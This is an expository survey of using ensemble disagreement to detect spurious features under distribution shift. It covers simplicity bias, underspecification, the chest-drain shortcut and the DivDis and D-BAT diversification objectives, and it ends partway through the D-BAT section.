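# Ensemble disagreement as a signal for detecting spurious features under distribution shift

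## What problem is ensemble disagreement meant to solve?

An ensemble is a group of machine learning models that perform the same task, and ensemble disagreement is the extent to which they give different answers to the same input. Several models can fit the same training data while relying on different features of it. These models agree on familiar inputs but disagree on new ones where those features no longer occur together. Researchers look for such inputs because they hope to find out, before deploying a model, that it may have learned to rely on the wrong features.

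Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate the problem with cows and camels. Every training photo shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal scores 100% on such photos, and so does a classifier that recognises only the background. These labelled photos are the source data. The photos that the classifier will face afterwards, usually without labels, are the target data, and there a cow may stand on a beach. Take 1,000 target photos, spread evenly over the four combinations:

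| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 250 photos; both classifiers predict "cow" | 250 photos; animal classifier predicts "cow", background classifier "camel" |
| Camel | 250 photos; animal classifier predicts "camel", background classifier "cow" | 250 photos; both classifiers predict "camel" |

The classifiers agree on cows on grass and camels on sand. They disagree on the other 500 photos, called conflicting examples, where the animal and background point to different labels. The animal is called the causal feature because it defines the intended label and keeps predicting it after the shift from source to target data, although none of the methods establishes causation. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the source data but loses its predictive power in the target data.

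The mix rate is the share of target examples that are conflicting, here 500/1,000 = 0.5. In a target set with 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, and 50 photos each of cows on sand and camels on grass, it is 100/1,000 = 0.1. Each classifier is a hypothesis, a function that fits the source data. A hypothesis can be a separate model or one output head of a shared network. The disagreement rate is the share of examples on which two hypotheses predict different labels. In this example it equals the mix rate, and the background classifier's accuracy is one minus that rate, or 50% on the first set and 90% on the second. The disagreement and mix rates match because there are only two labels and each of the two classifiers uses a single feature perfectly. Real networks blend features and make ordinary mistakes, so their disagreement rate can be higher or lower than the mix rate.

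Disagreement shows which photos the classifiers label differently, but not which classifier is right. The same source photos could be used to sort landscapes, and then the background would be the causal feature and the animal the spurious one. Choosing between the classifiers therefore requires information from outside the source data, such as a few target labels. Using such information to choose one of several trained hypotheses is called disambiguation. A single label is enough here if the photo shows a cow on sand, but even a hundred labels for cows on grass wouldn't help, because the classifiers agree on those photos.

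### The functions that fit the source data

Let F be the set of functions that a model can express, and let R(f) be the source risk of a function f, its expected loss on examples from the source distribution. Lee and colleagues define the near-optimal set as

F_ε = { f ∈ F : R(f) ≤ ε }

for some small tolerance ε ≥ 0. The animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to it, even at ε = 0.

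Engineers normally choose between models by comparing them on held-out data, which are kept back from training. But held-out source data come from the source distribution, so they contain no cows on sand either, and a million more such photos would not separate the two classifiers. If the loss is the error rate, two members of F_ε can differ on at most a share 2ε of source examples, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. For example, two models that each err on 1% of source photos differ on at most 2% of them. No such bound holds on the target data, where the two classifiers above differ on half the photos. Lee and colleagues therefore compare hypotheses by their predictions on unlabelled target examples, treating two functions as equivalent if they agree on every one.

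Underspecification occurs when several functions fit the source data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show that it can occur without a neural network. Early in a simulated epidemic, the case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate β minus 1/D, where D is how long a patient stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same growth rate and so fit the early counts equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

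They then looked for the same thing in large networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. All the copies scored close to 75.9% on held-out ImageNet photos. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of images, against 25% for ImageNet photos of the same classes. The 51% figure does not show that any two copies relied on different features, because the copies were right on only 26% of ObjectNet images, and networks that are wrong that often can disagree by giving different wrong answers.

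Their experiment with BERT, a language model, comes closer to showing that. They fine-tuned it 100 times to score how similar two sentences are, and all the runs performed about equally well on the ordinary test. They also measured whether each run rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between this difference in similarity and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs. The seed therefore changed how much a model relied on one identifiable spurious feature, the association between gender and profession.

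Some failures after a shift have a cause other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe structural failures, in which the best possible predictor on the source data has to use the spurious feature. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may know things that the photo does not show, so the ink adds real information in the source data. A classifier that ignores the ink may therefore fall outside the near-optimal set, in which case comparing the members of that set cannot find it.

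It also matters whether the source data contain conflicting examples. The spurious correlation is complete if they contain none and incomplete if they contain a few. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) compare the training data with an ideal collection that has cows and camels on every background. They prove that if the training data cover all the same inputs, only in different proportions, and the labels follow the same rule, then the most compact representation sufficient for predicting the label is the same in both. If the training data lack some combinations, their most compact representation can contain spurious features. An incomplete correlation can therefore, in principle, rule out a classifier that uses only the background. If 5% of cows and camels are on the wrong background, that classifier has a source error of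 5% and is not in F_ε for any smaller ε. In practice this offers limited protection, because a large network can memorize the few conflicting photos without learning a rule that carries over to new ones.

### Why ordinary training picks the background

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average loss on the source data. This objective does not favour the animal over the background, but trained networks tend to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore the others, a tendency called simplicity bias.

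Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how easy a feature is by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. They also built a dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image stacks a handwritten digit and a photo of a vehicle. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half predicts the label. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half across the test images, so that it no longer went with the label, and checked whether the predictions changed. In each of four standard architectures, shuffling the vehicles had no effect on the predictions, while shuffling the digits destroyed their accuracy. The vehicles were still learnable, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

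The bias persisted in synthetic data where the easy feature could give only 95% accuracy and each harder feature could give 100%. The networks still used the easy feature and stopped at about 95%. Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, whose weights on the harder feature hardly move from their starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images, where features are easy to define, and they give a general definition for one-hidden-layer networks.

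The loss function is part of the explanation. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In the cow example, separating green from yellow brings the loss close to zero early in training, and little error remains to make the network learn the animal's shape. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution and fails elsewhere. Which rules are easy to learn also depends on the architecture. In their toy data, stars and moons always appeared in particular corners, and a fully connected network learned the corners instead of the shapes. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it could not have learned that shortcut.

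The spurious feature may not be the easier one to learn. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that it is easier to learn in real data, but where this is false, simplicity bias helps the user by favouring the feature that isn't spurious.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The best-known real case comes from chest X-rays. Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, is usually treated with a chest drain, a thin tube that removes air from the chest and is visible on the X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random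 patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients without a drain are the untreated ones, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

The gap alone does not prove that the network used the drain, since untreated cases might be harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence from two X-ray collections, where models were more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the disease. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training data in which three quarters of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with one quarter of the other patients. After ordinary training, the AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, and 0.23 on those with only one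 of the two. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the network mostly ranked the second group in reverse, even though a quarter of its training data contradicted the shortcut. Using large pretrained image models did not remove the problem.

However, the network still detected signs of the disease. When Kina and Petersen recalibrated its scores separately for images with and without a drain, the AUC on conflicting cases rose to 0.73. This simplicity bias is milder than in MNIST-CIFAR, where the network ignored the vehicles entirely.

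The drain case is also harder to classify than the cow case. Lee and colleagues cite it as an example of underspecification, whereas D'Amour and colleagues list markers of a doctor's judgement among the structural failures. The second reading is persuasive when the collapse is hard to see on the image, because the drain then improves predictions on the source data.

### From one model to several

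Underspecification and simplicity bias have opposite effects on ensemble disagreement. If the random seed determines which feature a network learns, as in underspecification, some networks in the ensemble will rely on the animal and others on the background, so they will disagree about an image of a cow on sand. If simplicity bias leads every network to rely on the background because it is the simpler feature, they will all label the cow a camel.

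A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained in the same way from different random starts, so the differences between the networks come from their random seeds. A diversification method instead trains models to agree on source data and disagree on separate unlabelled data, so at least one of them has to use something other than the easiest feature.

### Test beds and terms

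Most of the evidence comes from a few datasets. Studies on them usually report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature.

- Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built from cut-out bird photos, asks for waterbird or landbird, with 95% of each on the matching background in training and an even split in the test set.
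- CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious feature.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction.
- MNIST-CIFAR is the stacked digit and vehicle test, with a complete correlation from the start.
- Camelyon17 asks whether a patch of lymph node tissue contains a tumour, and the target patches come from a hospital that is absent from the source data.
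- Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, among them clip art and product photos, and tests whether a classifier carries over from one style to another.

On the first three datasets, Sagawa and colleagues compared average accuracy with accuracy on the worst group. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached average test accuracies of 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5%, and worst-group accuracies of 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively. The Waterbirds network had classified every training image correctly, including the smallest group, 56 images of waterbirds on land.

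The suffix "CC", as in Waterbirds-CC, marks a version from which Lee and colleagues removed the conflicting training examples, making the correlation complete. Their CelebA-CC also replaces hair colour and gender with four other pairs of attributes, such as open mouth (the label) and lipstick (the spurious feature).

The literature has no standard term for the share of conflicting examples, and similar terms refer to different quantities. Lee and colleagues use "mix ratio" to describe the source data. It is 0 when the source correlation is complete and 1 when the source data look like the uncorrelated target data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses "spurious ratio" for the share of examples on which the spurious hypothesis gives the true label. With one spurious feature, the mix rate of a target set (its share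 of conflicting examples) is one minus its spurious ratio. The two are easy to confuse because both are 0.5 for a balanced set, but the set with 100 conflicting photos in 1,000 has a spurious ratio of 0.9 and a mix rate of 0.1.

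## Do ordinary ensembles disagree where a spurious feature fails?

Whether the members of a deep ensemble disagree about a cow on sand depends on how much their random seeds change what each one learns about animals and backgrounds. The disagreement rate is a crude measure of this because it ignores each member's confidence. Most studies of deep ensembles therefore calculate disagreement from the predicted probabilities.

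### Scoring disagreement with entropy

The usual score starts from entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. If a classifier gives class k the probability p_k, the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With two classes it is highest, at log 2 ≈ 0.693, when each has half. An ensemble averages the predictions p_1, …, p_M of its M members into a single prediction p̄, whose entropy has two parts:

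H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The first part is the members' average entropy, which measures how uncertain their individual predictions are. The second part, I, is the mutual information, which comes entirely from differences between the members' predictions. It is zero only if all members give the same probabilities.

The table gives these quantities in nats for four possible two-member ensembles and one photo of a cow on sand. Each pair of numbers lists the probability of "cow" first and "camel" second.

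| Members' predictions | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.99) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 |

The first two ensembles both average to (0.5, 0.5), so they have the same total entropy. Only mutual information distinguishes the ensemble that pairs an animal classifier with a background classifier from the one whose members are both unsure. In the third row, both members rely on the background and are confidently wrong, and their mutual information is zero. The members in the last row predict different labels, so they count fully towards the disagreement rate, but their probabilities hardly differ.

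Many researchers interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise that more data would not remove, and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. The third row shows why this interpretation is risky. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) applies the same split to independently trained detectors but does not treat their mutual information as a calibrated probability of error.

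### Digits with a colour shortcut

Mutual information is highest when members are certain and contradict each other, but some researchers doubt that this is how an ensemble should represent ignorance. For a coin of unknown bias, an ensemble spread evenly over every possible bias has a mutual information of only 0.19 nats, while one split between "always heads" and "always tails" has 0.69. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, argue that both patterns occur, and that shortcuts in the training data produce the split between certain, contradictory members.

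To test this, they sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and trained ensembles of three small convolutional networks on 10,000 images. In one version of the data they coloured whole images red, green or blue according to class, and in another they coloured a single pixel in the top left corner. They coloured 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images this way. The test images were uncoloured pictures of the digit 0, which the networks had never seen.

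Without a shortcut, the scores varied widely from image to image, and the networks disagreed completely on few images. With whole-image colour in 95% or 100% of the training data, the three networks were almost certain of their answers and the mutual information was close to its maximum, so they were putting the same 0 in three different classes. The single pixel had a similar but weaker effect at 95%, and at 100% the networks began to agree again as training went on. The published plots cover only the least confident fifth of predictions, but with every training image coloured, Wimmer and colleagues found full disagreement on virtually all the test images.

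An uncoloured 0 differs from the cow on sand because it belongs to none of the three classes and has no colour to point to the wrong one, so it is not a conflicting example. Three networks that all rely on colour can still give three different answers to it, because nothing in their training determined what to predict when colour is missing. Accuracy on uncoloured images of the familiar digits supports this explanation. The ensemble scored 97% after training without a shortcut and 41% after training with every image coloured, where guessing would give 33%. Most of the disagreement may therefore have come from members that all relied on the missing colour. Such disagreement is still a useful warning, but it doesn't show that any member had learned the digit's shape.

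Wimmer and colleagues add two caveats. Ambiguous or contradictory data can also lead members to learn conflicting rules, although such data should raise each member's own entropy, which leaves less room for mutual information. And if the members all learn the same shortcut, they may agree and keep the score low.

### When averaging corrects the shortcut

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, used test images in which the two features do conflict. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of digits on photographs. Each digit had its own set of background photos, so the background fully determined the label in the source data. For the test, Hidayat kept the same photos but reassigned the sets to different digits. The number of backgrounds per digit controlled how hard the shortcut was to learn, since a network that relies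 on backgrounds has to memorise all of them.

With four backgrounds per digit, a single small network got 37.5% of the test images right, and averaging eight networks raised this to only 42.1%. With eight backgrounds, averaging raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%, and most of the gain came from adding the second network. With 32 or more, a single network already scored above 91%, so averaging could add little. Averaging therefore helped most at intermediate difficulty, where some training runs had learned more of the digit than others. Consistent with this, accuracy there also depended most on which networks Hidayat averaged.

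The thesis also reports how often the prediction matched the digit the background belonged to. At eight backgrounds, this share fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. The ensemble's accuracy and its share of background matches total more than 100%, so the reassignment must have left some digits on their own backgrounds. Hidayat did not measure what individual members relied on. Some may have ignored the background, or all may have used it in part and made errors that cancelled out.

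The result depends heavily on the loss. Hidayat used mean squared error in the main experiments. With cross-entropy, which is more common for classification, accuracy at eight backgrounds was 33.1 points lower for the single network and 51.1 points lower for the ensemble. This left them at about 38% and 37%, so ensembling did not improve accuracy. The largest gain from ensembling under cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at 16 backgrounds.

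A larger network can also do better than several small ones. With 16 backgrounds, one network with 369,000 parameters beat a pair with 349,000 in total by 25.4 points, after Hidayat excluded runs that did not fit the source data. But with eight backgrounds, the same large network scored 26.6%, compared with 71.3% for a network with 62,000 parameters, perhaps because the larger network could memorise more backgrounds.

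When entirely new backgrounds replaced the familiar ones, averaging now raised accuracy from 45.7% to 67.6% with four backgrounds per digit in training. Unfamiliar backgrounds probably lead the members to different errors, which averaging can cancel, whereas a familiar background on the wrong digit pushes them all towards the same wrong answer. The same reasoning fits the uncoloured digits, where the shortcut was also missing rather than misleading.

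### Disagreement on ordinary shifted data

Both experiments used planted shortcuts. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) studied more ordinary shifts and found that disagreement added little. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of object, and three on ImageNet, then compared each ensemble's disagreement on normal and shifted test images. The shifted images included CINIC10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR10 but takes its photos from another source.

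They replaced entropy with U(p) = 1 − Σ_k p_k², which is also 0 for a fully certain prediction and grows as the probability spreads out. The ensemble's U is the average U of its members plus the variance of their predictions. The first ensemble in the table above has a U of 0.50, of which 0.48 is variance.

The variance was higher on shifted images, as earlier work had found, but so was the members' own uncertainty. When Abe and colleagues compared only images on which the members were equally unsure, the variance on normal and shifted images was almost the same. The remaining differences were either a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Members tend to be less sure about shifted images, and unsure members differ more from one another whether or not the image is shifted.

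If so, a single network's uncertainty should provide much of the same signal as an ensemble's disagreement. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that it can be better at detecting images from outside the training distribution at ImageNet scale. On some datasets, the false positive rate was 30–40% worse with mutual information, a measure of ensemble disagreement, than with the entropy of one network.

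These findings are compatible with those on coloured digits. CINIC10 differs from CIFAR10 in where its photos come from, and it has no planted feature that predicts the label in one set and fails in the other. In the colour experiment, the members were nearly certain and still contradicted one another. A comparison at a fixed level of member uncertainty, like the one Abe and colleagues made, would probably have revealed this disagreement. To find spurious features, it makes sense to look for images on which confident members disagree, since a general rise in disagreement may only reflect harder images.

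Abe and colleagues also examined what the variance measures, if not unfamiliarity. For each image, they measured how much the prediction improved from averaging four networks, and how much it improved from using one wider network instead. The two gains had a correlation of 0.81 on normal images and 0.77 on shifted ones, so disagreement tended to be higher on images where a larger network would do better.

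Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, later proved a version of this for random-feature models, which keep a random first layer and train only the last. If each model has more features than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many models equals a single infinitely wide one, and the variance between members is their expected squared distance from that wide model. So if the infinitely wide model relies on the background, a large enough ensemble does too, and the disagreement among its members measures their distance from a predictor that is wrong about the cow on sand.

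*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives the most favourable of the other replies on how much can be learned by varying the random seed. It divides a model's uncertainty into a part due to randomness in training and a part due to the particular sample of training data. Ensembles capture the first part, which appeared to be larger in its experiments. But neither part covers the cow on sand, because no source sample contains one.

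Two studies from 2026 found cases where using different random seeds made very little difference. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) found that the members of ensembles trained on graph data, such as molecules, converged to very similar predictions. On classification tasks, the ensembles gave the correct labels less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did, compared with roughly 20% in well-known image studies. The gains were no larger under distribution shift. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examined models that predict the next states of a simulated environment from frozen features, which training does not change. When the models received unfamiliar sequences of actions, their physical error after ten steps was 2.6 times as high as on familiar ones, but their disagreement was only 1.2 times as high.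 By step 50, their disagreement was lower than on familiar sequences.

### When random starts lead to different features

Random starts help expose a spurious feature only if they lead different ensemble members to different features. Lee and colleagues tested this with a toy problem where each input is three numbers, any one of which predicts the label in the source data. They measured how strongly each network's predictions correlated with each number. Independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three. The heads that their diversification method produced relied much more on single numbers.

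Choosing between an ensemble's members helps little if they have all learned much the same thing. On Waterbirds-CC, where the background predicts the bird perfectly in training, an ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. When Lee and colleagues used target labels to pick the better network, it rose only to 36.0%.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives a formula that shows what a random start can contribute. It applies to a linear model with more weights than training examples. Training adjusts the weights only in directions that the examples constrain, and in all other directions they keep their starting values. If the starting weights are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation α, the variance of the members' predictions for a new input x is

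α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies in the unconstrained directions.

The cow example fits this form if the animal is coded as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, the background as +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the target output as +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". Source photos are then (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and training on them determines only the sum of the two weights. The prediction for a cow on sand, (1, −1), is the difference between the weights, which training leaves at its random starting value. Half the members will therefore predict "cow" and half "camel". With α = 0.1, the standard deviation of these predictions is only 0.14, so a score based on their size would be low even though the labels split evenly.

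If the background is a stronger signal, coded as +3 and −3, the average prediction for a cow on sand becomes −0.8 and the standard deviation 0.19, so practically every member predicts "camel". If α were then raised to 1, about a third of them would predict "cow". Although the source photos are equally ambiguous in all these cases, the amount of disagreement depends on the strength of the background and the size of the starting weights.

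Young also proves that disagreement can vanish while the ambiguity remains, if training has a single best solution and every member reaches it. In an experiment showing this, the labels of one kind of input depended on a hidden coin flip about which the training data held no information. All eight members learned the best available prediction, 50/50. Their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty about the coin stayed at 0.368. The members' own entropy would still give a warning here, but neither entropy nor disagreement would do so if all the members learned the same confident shortcut.

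Whether real networks in an ensemble disagree depends largely on how much the features differ in difficulty. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly, and the networks used only the simple one. Morwani and colleagues prove that if one feature separates the classes with a straight boundary, a network with one hidden layer relies almost exclusively on it, however many other features would need a curved boundary. Under these conditions, a new random start is unlikely to change which feature the network uses.

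Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, varied the gap in difficulty. They stacked two images, one as the spurious feature and one as the intended feature, and made both predict the label perfectly. Their measure of difficulty was the average number of layers a network needs before its classification of an image settles. They trained a network four times on each combination and then blanked out the spurious half:

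| Spurious feature (layers) | Intended feature (layers) | Accuracy without the spurious half |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle photos (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% ± 0.30 |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% ± 2.96 |
| White patch (1.1) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 68.78% ± 20.03 |

In the first two combinations, the four runs gave nearly the same result because every network learned the easier feature. An ensemble of these networks would have shown little disagreement, and in the second combination it would have been wrong. The runs differed widely in the third combination, which has the smallest gap. This suggests that some networks learned the digits and others relied mostly on the patch. Four runs are too few to estimate how often each happens, but the pattern fits Hidayat's finding that ensembles gain most when the shortcut is neither very easy nor very hard.

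Ensemble members can differ in more than their seeds. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function, the non-linear step inside each unit of a network, can make the network rely more on either half of the MNIST-CIFAR images. But after enough training, the networks again relied mainly on the simpler half. Abe and colleagues built ensembles from different architectures. On shifted data, these ensembles were no more accurate than single networks with the same accuracy on normal data.

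## How are models trained to disagree on unlabelled examples?

An ordinary ensemble leaves it to the random seed whether any member learns to recognise the animal. In 2022, two groups working at the same time made disagreement part of the training objective instead. Their methods, DivDis and D-BAT, both train hypotheses on labelled source photos and penalise them for agreeing on a separate set of unlabelled photos. Benoit and colleagues write the two objectives in one common form. For K hypotheses h_1, …, h_K, training minimises

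Σ_k R(h_k) + α · (average of A(h_j, h_k) over all pairs)

where R is the source risk, A measures how much two hypotheses agree on the unlabelled photos, and α sets the weight of that penalty. Two background classifiers agree about a cow on sand, so they pay the penalty, which gives one of them a reason to switch to the animal. The methods differ in how they define A and in whether they train the hypotheses together or one after another.

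### DivDis: heads with independent predictions

DivDis is the method that Lee and colleagues introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. A single network turns each photo into a list of features, and several small output heads (usually two) calculate label probabilities from that list. Each training step takes one batch of labelled source photos and one batch of unlabelled target photos, and adjusts the network and all its heads to reduce

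Σ_i L_source(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_label(f_i)

L_source is the usual cross-entropy loss of head f_i on the source labels. L_MI is the mutual information between the labels that two heads predict over the target batch:

L_MI(f_i, f_j) = Σ_a Σ_b p_ij(a, b) log [ p_ij(a, b) / (p_i(a) p_j(b)) ]

Here p_i(a) is the average probability that head i gives to label a across the batch. For each photo, the program multiplies the probability that head i gives to a by the probability that head j gives to b, then averages these products across the batch to get p_ij(a, b). L_MI is zero when the two heads' predictions are statistically independent, so knowing one head's label for a random target photo doesn't help in guessing the other's.

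L_MI differs from the mutual information used to score ensembles, although both have the same name. The ensemble score is computed on one photo and is high when members contradict each other, whereas L_MI is computed over many photos and is high when one head's predictions reveal the other's. An animal classifier paired with a background classifier has a high ensemble score on a photo of a cow on sand, but an L_MI of zero over a balanced target set. Models can also be trained on the per-photo score. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads to classify clean images correctly and to differ on blurred ones. It measures the difference with the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is another name for the ensemble score. The method is meant to detect unfamiliar satellite and aerial images, so it needs no target data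 and does not try to separate a causal feature from a spurious one.

The table shows why Lee and colleagues chose independence. Its values are for the case where one head is a fully confident background classifier and the target set is the balanced one, with 250 photos of each combination. Mutual information and the label penalty L_label are in nats.

| The other head | Disagreement rate | Mutual information | Label penalty |
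|---|---|---|---|
| Also a background classifier | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Background classifier with its target labels swapped | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Animal classifier | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts "cow" for every target photo | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |

If the loss simply rewarded disagreement, the best head would be one that swaps the background classifier's labels on target photos. It would disagree on every target photo while using the same feature. It could still fit the source data if the network can tell target photos from source photos, for instance because a different camera took them. A loss that penalises mutual information gives the swapped head no advantage over an exact copy, because in both cases one head's answer determines the other's. This loss favours the animal classifier, whose mutual information with the background classifier is zero.

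The loss also favours confident predictions based on the animal over uncertain ones. Suppose a head classifies cows on grass and camels on sand correctly but gives a probability of 0.5 for every photo in which the animal and background conflict. Its mutual information with the background classifier is 0.13, so it can still lower the loss by confidently classifying those photos by the animal.

A head that predicts "cow" for every target photo is independent of everything, because its answer never varies. The last term of the loss rules this out. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the head's average predictions on the target batch and a set of label proportions that the user supplies:

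L_label(f_i) = Σ_a p_i(a) log [ p_i(a) / p(a) ]

Users who expect the same mix of labels after the shift can take the proportions p from the source data. When Lee and colleagues removed this term, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.5% on Waterbirds-CC and from 71.5% to 67.6% on MultiNLI-CC. Removing it had practically no effect on two of their four CelebA-CC tasks. The exact proportions mattered little on Waterbirds, where setting one class's share to 0.1 still gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

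Lee and colleagues trained two heads on a toy problem whose inputs are points on a plane. The source points lie in two opposite quadrants, where either coordinate predicts the label, while the target points cover all four. For roughly the first 100 steps, both heads moved towards the boundary that ordinary training finds, so their source loss fell while their mutual information rose. After that, the mutual information fell too, and the heads separated until one relied on the horizontal coordinate and the other on the vertical one. When they added noise to the coordinate that defines the true label to make it harder to learn, one head still learned to use that coordinate. With 20 linear heads, the boundaries spread over the whole range of lines consistent with the source data.

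Each step processes two batches instead of one, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary training step. The batches cannot be too small. In a batch of one photo, p_ij(a, b) always equals p_i(a) p_j(b), so the mutual information is zero whatever the heads predict.

### D-BAT: preparing for the worst case

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduce D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) in *Agree to Disagree*. They start from a model h₁ that already fits the source data and ask how wrong it could be on the target data.

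Let L_T(h, h′) be the average loss on target examples when h makes the predictions and h′ supplies the labels. The loss of interest is L_T(h₁, h_T), where h_T gives the true target labels, and nobody can calculate it without those labels. Let F* be the set of functions with the lowest possible source loss, and suppose that at least one of them, h*, also labels the target data correctly. Replacing h_T with h* then changes nothing, and since h* belongs to F*, its value cannot exceed the largest value in that set:

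L_T(h₁, h_T) = L_T(h₁, h*) ≤ max_{h ∈ F*} L_T(h₁, h)

The right-hand side contains no target labels. D-BAT tries to train the function that attains the maximum. This function fits the source data as well as possible and otherwise differs from h₁ as much as possible.

Suppose h₁ is the background classifier, the loss is the error rate, and the target photos are the balanced set. Any function in F* must classify cows on grass and camels on sand correctly, so it can differ from h₁ only on the 500 conflicting photos. The animal classifier differs on all of them, so the bound is 0.5, which is also the background classifier's real error. But if h₁ is the animal classifier, the background classifier differs from it on the same 500 photos and the bound is again 0.5, although the real error is now zero. The derivation explains why it makes sense to train the model that differs most from h₁ while fitting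 the source data, but it gives no reason to trust either model over the other.

Domain adaptation theory, which studies how models carry over from one distribution to another, already used a similar worst case called the discrepancy. It took the maximum over all functions. Restricting the maximum to functions that fit the source data gives a tighter bound when the source and target tasks are closely related. The bound also assumes that h* exists, which may be false in structural failures such as the skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks.

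To get a trainable objective, Pagliardini and colleagues make two changes. They minimise agreement instead of maximising loss, and they replace the strict requirement that h₂ belong to F* with an ordinary source loss:

minimise over h₂: R(h₂) + α · A(h₁, h₂)

For two labels, 0 and 1, the agreement on one unlabelled photo is

A = −log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models predict. The expression in brackets is the chance of getting two different labels when drawing one label at random from each model's prediction. If the first model gives "camel" a probability of 0.9, the penalty depends on the second model as follows:

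| Second model's probability of "camel" | Chance that the labels differ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.20 |

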